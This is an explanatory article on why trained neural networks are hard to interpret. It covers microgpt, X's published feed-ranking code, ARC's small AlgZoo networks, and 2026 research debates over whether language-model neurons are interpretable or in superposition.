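# Why learned neural-network algorithms are hard to read, and how new inputs expose their faults

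## What does a neural network's source code tell you about its behaviour?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an email, a photograph or a question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It starts with random values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Neural networks filter spam, rank social media feeds and produce the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

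People ordinarily find out what a program does by reading its source code, but this yields rather little when the program is a neural network. The procedure that a trained network's weights carry out is called its learned algorithm, whether or not anyone can state it. Developers can measure how often a network answers correctly on examples like those in its training data, but they usually can't say which procedure produces those answers or what it will do with a new kind of input. Some researchers therefore try to read the weights, while others build unfamiliar inputs on which a faulty procedure will visibly go wrong.

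### A spam filter written two ways

Suppose a programmer wants to keep junk out of an inbox. The hand-written version can be as short as this:

```
if "free money" in message and sender not in address_book:
    move_to_spam(message)
```

Anyone who reads these lines can predict what they do. A friend's message about free money stays in the inbox, and so does a stranger's message about "fr3e money". The rule is poor, but a reader can see its faults in the code before any message is misfiled.

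A network for the same job first needs the message as numbers. Take three: how often the word "free" occurs (*x*₁), how many links there are (*x*₂), and whether the sender is in the address book (*x*₃, which is 1 or 0). A neuron is a single unit inside the network that combines several numbers into one, typically like this:

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*)

Here the three *w*'s and *b* are weights. The result *a* is an activation, a number the network computes internally while processing one input. Say training has produced the weights 1.2, 0.7 and −2.1, with *b* = −0.4. A stranger's message with "free" twice and one link gives 2.4 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 2.7. The same message from a friend gives 0.6. The activation depends on the message, while the weights stay fixed. A real filter would have many neurons arranged in layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's activations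 as its inputs. The last layer would turn its activations into a probability that the message is spam.

To train the filter, the programmer collects messages that people have already sorted. For each one the network gives some probability *p* to the correct label, and the training procedure computes a loss, commonly −log *p*. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The procedure then works out the gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

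*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. Then it does the same with the next message, thousands or millions of times over.

So the second filter's source code contains the formula for a neuron, the number of layers and the training procedure, but it doesn't have to include anything about free money.

The difference matters most for inputs unlike the training data. A familiar (in-distribution) input comes from the same source as the training data. A novel (out-of-distribution) input differs from that data in a way that matters to the question asked. For a filter trained on English office mail, tomorrow's English office mail is familiar, and a message in Portuguese is novel. Anyone can work out from the two lines of the hand-written rule that it will leave the Portuguese message in the inbox unless the message happens to contain the English phrase.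 The network will produce a probability for any message, but one has to run it to find out what that probability is.

### Two hundred lines that train a language model

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published *microgpt* in February 2026. It may be the smallest complete example of such source code, a single Python file of about 200 lines that needs no other software. The program trains a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and then uses the model to generate new text. The model is a small transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The training text is a list of about 32,000 first names, and the pieces are the 26 letters plus one marker for the start or end of a name.

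The network has 4,192 weights, and the file shows which part of the network each one belongs to. A table that gives every symbol its own list of 16 numbers uses 432 weights, and a similar table for the 16 possible positions in a name uses 256. Attention, which brings in information from earlier letters, uses 1,024. The part that then processes each position separately uses 2,048, and the last 432 turn the result into a score for each possible next symbol.

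The file doesn't contain the trained value of any of these weights. It fills every table with random numbers close to zero, and the weights get useful values only when someone runs the program. Karpathy's blog post *microgpt*, which accompanies the code, gives a small example of the calculation involved. Let *L* = *ab* + *a*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. The gradient of *L* with respect to *a* is *b* + 1 = 4, so raising *a* by 0.001 raises *L* by about 0.004. The program calculates a gradient like this for all 4,192 weights at each of 1,000 training steps, which takes about a minute in total on a laptop. The loss starts near 3.3, which is −log(1/27), the value for guessing blindly among 27 symbols. It ends near 2.37, about the value for guessing among 11. The program then prints invented names such as "kamon", "vialan" and "karia".

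Some facts about the network's behaviour follow from the code alone, whatever the weights turn out to be. The loop that generates a name stops after 16 symbols, so the program cannot print a longer one. It can print only characters that occur in the training file, and each letter depends only on those before it. But the trained network's output also reflects patterns that are not written in the code, such as names often starting with a consonant and "q" and "u" tending to go together. Karpathy explains that the model has no explicit rules; "it learns a probability distribution that happens to reflect them."

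Karpathy adds that if you replace the list of names with city names, Pokémon names or short poems, the model will learn to generate those, with the rest of the code unchanged. One commenter on the code used the design, at about the same size, to generate stories in emoji, and another adapted it to melodies.

In a sense, the source code and data together determine the network's behaviour. The file even sets the starting point of Python's random number generator, so two people who run it on the same names under the same conditions should get the same weights. But the only known way to get from the code and data to the behaviour is to run the training, which produces 4,192 numbers and no description of what they do. An outsider can't do even this for a commercial model. Developers rarely publish the training text, and according to Karpathy, such models are trained on trillions of tokens (words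 or pieces of words), have hundreds of billions of weights, and take months to train on thousands of processors.

### The code behind X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, is one of the few companies that have published the source code of a large learned system people use every day, and it has done so more than once. The code runs the "For You" feed, which picks and orders posts for each user.

The first release came on 31 March 2023. Twitter said it aimed to be as transparent as possible while withholding code that could endanger users' safety and privacy or help bad actors. The published system consisted of many services. According to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter on the later releases, it had hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are quantities that engineers chose to compute and feed into a model. Readers also found scoring rules. According to *What Can We Learn from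 Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to as 75 retweets.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that in Twitter's 2023 system, trained models rather than hand-written rules estimated how likely a user was to like, retweet or answer a tweet. Twitter released neither the models nor the data behind them, since both would expose users' private behaviour. It also kept the scoring formula outside the code because engineers adjusted it so often. Readers of the code did discover that it multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, which Twitter had not advertised for ordinary tweets. Doubling a score does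 not necessarily double a tweet's audience, because reach depends on how users react to what they see and how the system reacts in turn. Narayanan concluded that only Twitter could measure the effect, by experiment.

A new system appeared in a new repository in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised it on 10 January, with monthly updates to follow. The system's introduction, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), says the company's engineers "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". A heuristic is a rule that usually gives the right answer but fails on some inputs. A transformer named Phoenix replaces the features. Its main input is the record of what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and for each candidate post it estimates the probability of 15 different actions, from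 liking the post to reporting it.

A reader can still learn a fair amount from this. The filters are ordinary code. They remove duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. The code also keeps the network from comparing candidate posts with one another, so that a post's initial score does not depend on which others happen to be in the same batch. And the form of that score is explicit:

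score = Σ *cᵢ* · P(action *i*)

Each *cᵢ* is a coefficient that says how much an action counts. (xAI calls these numbers weights, but people set them by hand, and they are separate from the trained weights inside Phoenix.)

*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, lists the training data, the final model and the coefficients as missing from the January release. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, called the code less transparent than one might assume at first. He said earlier versions openly showed preferences for Musk's own posts. Any such preference would now be in the trained model, which may have learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That guess is plausible, but nobody can confirm or refute it from the published code.

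In January the repository's description of X's ranking model, xAI's *Phoenix* (2026), offered "example code". On 15 May xAI added the trained weights of a two-layer "mini" Phoenix, a small substitute for the network that ranks the feed, so that outsiders could run the program without training a model first. On 13 August X published much more. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the code that trains and serves the production version of Phoenix, together with synthetic data and scaled-down settings for experiments. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, cites Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, on the release of the central ranking code and the filters, but does not list the production network's trained weights among the released material. Training Phoenix on synthetic data produces a network whose weights, and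 therefore behaviour, differ from those of the production network.

The August release included the coefficients. According to Antipov, they are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link to share it, and −234 for a report. X's developers added a note the next day explaining that each coefficient multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take that action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like. The note was a correction, because many readers had taken the last figure to mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

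This example uses invented probabilities to compare two posts for one viewer. For the first post, Phoenix predicts a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.01% of a report, so the score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or about 0.077. For the second, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and 0.4% of a copied link, so the score is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, and the second post ranks higher. If the viewer doesn't follow the account that posted it, however, another hand-set rule multiplies its score by 0.75, which lowers it to 0.075 and puts the first post ahead. Anyone with the file and a calculator can follow these steps and argue about whether 0.75 is fair. But the code can't tell them why Phoenix predicted 4% and 0.4%, because it shows only how Phoenix does arithmetic.

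So X still has some hand-made rules, even though it removed its hand-made features. Antipov also found a penalty for authors who appear repeatedly in one feed and a boost for new authors with few followers. These rules are the parts of the system that outsiders can now discuss in detail. The rest of the code has become shorter and tidier, but more of the feed's behaviour now depends on numbers set during training. *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes the system as "one transformer model and a handful of pipes around it". Narayanan noted in 2023 that data matters more than code here. Two models with different algorithms and the same training data will generally behave more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data.

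### Why hand-written programs are easier to read, and where that ends

Programmers write source code for other programmers as well as for machines. They give variables names like `address_book`, split large programs into modules with separate jobs, and leave comments explaining why a line is there. Programs often also have a specification, a document describing what they should do, which a reviewer can compare with what they actually do. When the two-line spam filter hides an important message, its owner can find the line responsible and change it.

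Karpathy's file has most of these virtues as code. It has comments throughout and descriptive names such as `learning_rate`. The tables of weights also have names, such as `layer0.mlp_fc1`, but the individual numbers in them are identified only by row and column. A bad output can't be traced to a particular line either. The program uses at least 3,536 of its 4,192 weights to predict a single letter, and the function that does so contains no if-statement, so it runs the same lines for every letter. This is also why the usual check of how much code a set of tests has run means little for a network. There is no specification of what any one weight is for, because nobody had a purpose in mind for it.

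These advantages come from habit and craft, and they don't guarantee that a reader can predict what a program will do. Many teams wrote Twitter's 2023 code over a decade, and a person could read every line of it without being able to predict the feed. Henry Gordon Rice also proved a mathematical limit in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

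No checker can read the source code of a spam filter and correctly determine, for every possible filter, whether it will ever mark a friend's message as spam. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P and write a filter that runs P to its end and then marks every message as spam. This filter would mark friends' messages if P finishes, but would never mark anything if P runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine that for every program.

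Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, such as the 16-symbol limit in microgpt. The theorem does not cover a network of fixed size with a limited set of inputs. Such a network always finishes, so in principle one could try every input and record the results. In practice, this would take too long. One could give microgpt about 1.7 × 10²¹ different strings of up to 15 letters as the beginning of a name, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 50,000 years. The obstacles to understanding a network are its size and lack of readable structure, which are practical problems that people can sometimes get around.

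Before X's releases, many legal scholars held that the way to make automated decisions on loans, visas or tax audits accountable was to publish the code. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) replied in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient, because code is hard to analyse, even for experts, and computer science has other tools. For instance, an agency can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes its decision rule without revealing it, and later prove that a particular decision followed from that rule. The team gave a plainer example in an earlier blog post, also called *Accountable Algorithms* (2016). If a hospital system encrypts stored patient data, its designer can be more confident that an intruder won't get at the records, and an overseer can accept this without seeing all of the system's internals.

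The commitment idea also provides a way to check that the published code is the code that runs, which publication alone does not. Musk promised in July 2026 to let outside reviewers check this for X, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

Proving that a system applied its rule consistently doesn't show how the rule affects people. The law professor Pauline Kim made this point against Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). She argued that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code, so no constraint a designer builds in beforehand can guarantee its absence, and someone has to examine the outcomes as well. Her argument is stronger for learned systems, because they take their behaviour from records of what people did. Even if every coefficient in X's formula were unobjectionable, the feed could still favour whatever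 Phoenix had learned to predict from users' past clicks.

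## Why can't the weights be read like a program?

A network's weights determine everything it does, and anyone who has them can run it. Microgpt's 4,192 weights would fill about ten printed pages, but someone who studied those pages would have great trouble saying which names the program is likely to print. Some of the reasons are only inconvenient, but others have kept people from reading networks with a tenth as many weights.

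### No names, no fixed order, no fixed scale

Unlike the variables in a hand-written program, weights have no names. This makes them harder to read, but engineers can often work out what a program does even when only its machine code survives, without names or comments.

The size of a weight also doesn't show, by itself, how much its input affects the output. The trained spam filter's neuron multiplied the count of the word "free" by 1.2, and its activation for a stranger's message was 2.7. If we double all the neuron's weights, including *b*, the 1.2 becomes 2.4 and the activation becomes 5.4. If we then halve the weights by which later neurons multiply that activation, the filter's output stays the same for every possible message. We can likewise multiply the neuron's weights by any positive factor *c* and divide the later weights by *c*, because max(0, *cz*) = *c* · max(0, *z*).

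Neurons in the same layer can also swap places without changing the network's output, as long as their connections move with them. One layer of microgpt has 64 neurons, which can be ordered in about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ ways. Their order after training depends on the random numbers that training started from. A researcher who works out what the twelfth neuron does in one network therefore can't assume that the twelfth neuron does the same in another, even if both were trained on the same data.

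These freedoms don't affect what a network does, and a convention can remove some of them. For instance, a reader can rescale every neuron so that its first weight is +1 or −1.

### Many pieces, and no reward for tidiness

Depth is a more serious problem. A neuron of the form max(0, …) is off for inputs that make its activation 0 and on for the rest. As long as no neuron switches, a network of these neurons computes a single linear formula, which is easy to read. Each pattern of on and off neurons has its own formula, which applies in its own piece of the space of inputs. One could describe a small network completely by listing the pieces with their formulas, like the branches of a long if-statement.

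The pieces can multiply very fast, however. Take a layer of two neurons that computes

*f*(*x*) = 2 · max(0, *x*) − 4 · max(0, *x* − ½)

As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the result rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two pieces. If we feed the result into another identical layer, the graph has two peaks and four pieces. With twenty such layers, which contain only 40 neurons, the graph has 2²⁰ pieces, more than a million.

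This example has a short description, that each layer folds the line in half, because somebody designed it that way. A trained network may not have one. The loss −log *p* depends only on how much probability the network gives to the correct answer, not on whether its procedure is short or orderly. If a jumble of partial rules gives the correct answers slightly more probability than a clean algorithm would, the jumble has the lower loss. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, but a jumble of rules can also have small weights.

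### A network with ten weights

Networks small enough to print in full make it easiest to judge how much of this difficulty a patient reader can overcome. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks. Each has between 8 and 1,408 weights and was trained on a simple task. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

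These networks take in the numbers one at a time. At each step, every neuron's new activation depends on the current number and all the neurons' previous activations. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the activations into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

The smallest network in this family takes two numbers, *x* and then *y*, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two neurons, A and B, and ten weights. Two weights apply to the incoming number, four to the previous activations and four to the final scores. It is wrong about once in 13,000 times when the numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero). ARC set out to explain that error rate from the weights.

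The researchers first rescaled the neurons so that the weights on the incoming number were exactly +1 for A and −1 for B. After *x* arrives, A is therefore max(0, *x*) and B is max(0, −*x*). After *y* arrives, the activations are

A = max(0, *y* − *p* · max(0, *x*) + *q* · max(0, −*x*))

B = max(0, −*y* + *r* · max(0, *x*) − *s* · max(0, −*x*))

In the trained network, *p* and *s* are positive and at most 1, while *q* and *r* are at least 1. A raises the score of the first position and lowers that of the second, and B does the reverse. The second position's score minus the first's is therefore *v*B − *u*A, where *u* and *v* are positive numbers that come from the last four weights.

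If *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* were all exactly 1, A would be max(0, *y* − *x*) and B would be max(0, *x* − *y*). Only the neuron for the larger number would be on, and the network would always output the position of the smaller number. ARC built this version by hand, with every weight equal to +1 or −1, and it is right 100% of the time.

The trained weights are a little off. When *x* is positive, there are three pieces:

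| Value of *y* | Neurons on | Second position's lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than *px* | B | *v*(*rx* − *y*), always positive | second position, correct |
| between *px* and *rx* | A and B | (*up* + *vr*)*x* − (*u* + *v*)*y* | depends on the coefficients |
| more than *rx* | A | −*u*(*y* − *px*), always negative | first position, correct |

A negative *x* gives three more pieces of the same kind. In four of the six pieces, the signs and rough sizes of the weights are enough to prove that the answer is correct. The other two are wedges around the line *x* = *y*, where both neurons are on and have opposing effects. There the network is accurate only if the coefficients of *x* and *y* are nearly equal. ARC found that they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

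The error rate follows from geometry. The network switches its answer along a line slightly tilted from *x* = *y*, and it is wrong about points between the two lines. These points form two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin. A mismatch of one part in 2,048 makes each wedge 1/4,096 of a radian wide, so together they span 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of standard normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full turn is 2π radians, so the network is wrong on about 1 pair in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000.

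The calculation also shows that the network fails only on pairs of numbers that have the same sign and differ by less than about 0.05%. A tester who drew pairs at random would need many thousands of tries to find one.

### What counts as understanding a network

ARC calls a result like this a mechanistic estimate, meaning a prediction of a network's accuracy that someone deduces from its weights without running it on samples. Such an estimate can be poor. If a network has to choose among ten positions, a person who hasn't looked at the weights might put its accuracy at 10%. So ARC compares mechanistic estimates with the ordinary method, which is to run the network on random inputs and count the correct answers, to see which has the smaller average squared error for the same amount of computation. For the ten-weight network, the deduction does much better because it takes only a handful of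 operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to measure an error rate of 1 in 13,000.

Under ARC's stricter definition of "full understanding", an explanation is measured by how many bits of coincidence it leaves unexplained. One bit is the surprise of guessing one coin toss correctly. The explanation of the ten-weight network relied on the signs of ten weights and on whether each of four weights was larger or smaller than 1, which makes 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four easy pieces adds 4 bits, and finding that two pairs of coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds 22, for a total of 40. Once somebody has checked these facts, the network's accuracy is no longer surprising.

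A full understanding is an explanation that needs no more bits than training used to select the network. Nobody can measure that number exactly, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches it here, since training probably had to bring the two pairs of coefficients that close together.

The rule is meant to exclude explanations that only list what happens in every case. A list is short enough for a network with ten weights and six pieces. A network with 432 weights takes up 13,824 bits at 32 bits per weight, so an explanation that used one bit for each of a million pieces would be about seventy times too long. The rule seems a fair way to tell an explanation from a list of cases, though it is much stricter than what most people mean when they say they understand a machine.

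### 32 weights, then 432

ARC's next network has four neurons, takes three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. With 32 weights, it is already too deep for a list of its pieces to count as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many pieces at once. Their estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. They say they "more-or-less" fully understand this network, but are less sure of this than they are for the network with ten weights. They also built an improved network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

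With 16 neurons, ten numbers and 432 weights, the method breaks down. The network is 95.3% accurate. Each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ patterns on paper, although most of them can't occur. ARC's team looked instead for groups of neurons that do a recognisable job with little influence from the rest, and they found one. Neuron 2 takes the sum of the previous activations of neurons 2 and 4. Neuron 4 takes the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum. The sequence 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 gives:

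| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The sum is always the largest number so far (or 0, if all of them were negative), and neuron 4 is on only when a number is larger than all the earlier ones. Neurons 7, 6 and 1 build on this pair. Neuron 7 computes the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neurons 6 and 1 compute nearly the same gap, but each leaves out one earlier number. These gaps are useful for the task because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest.

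This looks like the start of a readable algorithm, and ARC turned it into one. Its researchers built a network by hand that computes the maximum with each of the ten positions left out in turn. The network is 99% accurate, but it has 22 neurons, six more than the trained network, so the trained network must be doing something at least partly different. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to parts of the hand-built design. The formulas for the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow as one neuron builds on another.

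ARC doesn't claim to understand this network, because the team can't deduce its 95.3% accuracy from what they know. Sampling is hard to beat here, since ten thousand runs take about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second, and typically give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. ARC has publicly challenged people to find a deductive method that does as well with the same amount of computation. The method must also work on average when noise has altered the weights enough to change the accuracy, so that nobody can win with a lucky guess. ARC says success on most of its larger networks would be a major research breakthrough.

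After ARC published the 432-weight network, several readers tried to interpret it. One found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and a term for how long ago the largest arrived. Another replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. The same reader found that switching off almost any single neuron, a test called ablation, badly damaged the accuracy. The network also seems to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first.

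The readers made most of these discoveries by running the network and measuring its activations, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to deduce such regularities from the weights. One reader did work out which neurons switch on and off after a large number arrives, which reduces the calculation to a series of linear steps. But that analysis covers inputs with two nonzero numbers, and the 95.3% figure is for inputs with ten. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on the collection given on 31 August 2026, ARC's Jacob Hilton (2026) still called such networks "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and proposed deductive estimates that match sampling as the practical intermediate goal.

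Large language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC concludes that anyone hoping to understand one completely should in practice be able to understand these small networks first. It acknowledges earlier attempts to completely understand somewhat different networks, such as ones trained to do modular addition (clock arithmetic). ARC's argument is sound for complete understanding, but weaker for people who want to know only some things about a large model. Most research on language models has had that more modest aim, and much of it starts from single neurons.

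### Do neurons have one job each?

A language model would be much easier to read if each neuron in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position in a text separately, stood for one thing. A researcher could then collect the passages that activate a neuron most, see what they have in common, and name the neuron. People have tried this for years, but they kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known one, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

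The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to register three concepts. The network could assign each concept a pair of activations:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by that concept's pair, adds the results and treats a negative total as 0. If only a cat is present, the check for "cat" gives 1 and the other two give 0, so two neurons have handled three concepts without error. If a cat and a car are present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for "cat" and "car" each give only about 0.5. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out and every check gives 0. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts rarely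 occur together. Thousands of neurons can hold far more concepts, with a little interference between them.

In this scheme the first neuron responds to cats, cars and rain, which have nothing in common. The network could just as well have paired the concepts differently. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into a longer list of units, only a few of which are on at a time.

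In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata had helped to establish the standard view. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the example that introduced superposition to the field, in which InceptionV1 appeared to spread a car detector over unrelated dog neurons. For this account to hold, a later part of the network would have to read the car detector back out of those neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing does, and knows of no second published example of the right form. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata says the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

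The essay's most direct evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, a network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. According to Cammarata, the smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, the small versions should instead have had many neurons that combined pairs of unrelated concepts.

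The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit counted each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference.

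What counts as one job is a matter of judgement. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on such choices and included it mainly because early reviewers wanted a rough number. Another neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth "recursive generalization" and considers it much less worrying than arbitrary mixing. It is easier to explain, but somebody who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not have predicted its response to "do it yourself".

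### Better measurements of neurons

Other studies from 2026 rely less on one person's judgement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computation can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder units. They used neurons to trace circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together perform an identifiable job.

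Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, on 10 November. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations at every step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had either a single role or one role that far outweighed the others.

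The team then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron under study and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a random one. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real. Tigges and colleagues still say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

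In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, because the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

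Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they add that neurons can help an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model. Their 1% is a share of sampled cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, so the figures support the same general conclusion but don't confirm each other.

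Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, because the model needs compression much more there. Linsefors thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If this is right, the neurons could be as clean as Cammarata believes while the signals passing between them remain in superposition.

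### How many neurons it takes

Clean neurons are of limited use if every prediction depends on a vast number of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It reports how many of the most active neurons each model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase in Goodfire's experiment.

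Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about twenty times higher. The number also rises in the other three families of dense models, which are models without a router:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
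|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions for a single token would total almost three million words. This count is fairly pessimistic because it includes everything that keeps the model's overall predictions nearly intact, while a researcher may care about only one feature of one answer. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced are meant for such questions. Still, the study shows that a "sparse" set of neurons can be very large even when it is a small percentage of the total, and that its size grows as models do.

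The group also questioned how far Goodfire's figure applies beyond the experts chosen for each token. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. The group hasn't checked for this effect in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. It also hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure, which concerns what neurons do and could be right regardless of the counts.

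### Knowing the neurons and knowing the network

Cammarata's essay drew some very enthusiastic reactions, but a few prominent researchers objected. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

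Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, because they describe different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a job that a person can name, while Hilton's figure is for how much of the model's computation anyone can account for. ARC's small networks show that the two can differ widely. The neurons that ARC decoded in the 432-weight network have formulas, which give much more information than a label such as "*Titanic*", but the researchers still can't deduce how often the network is right.

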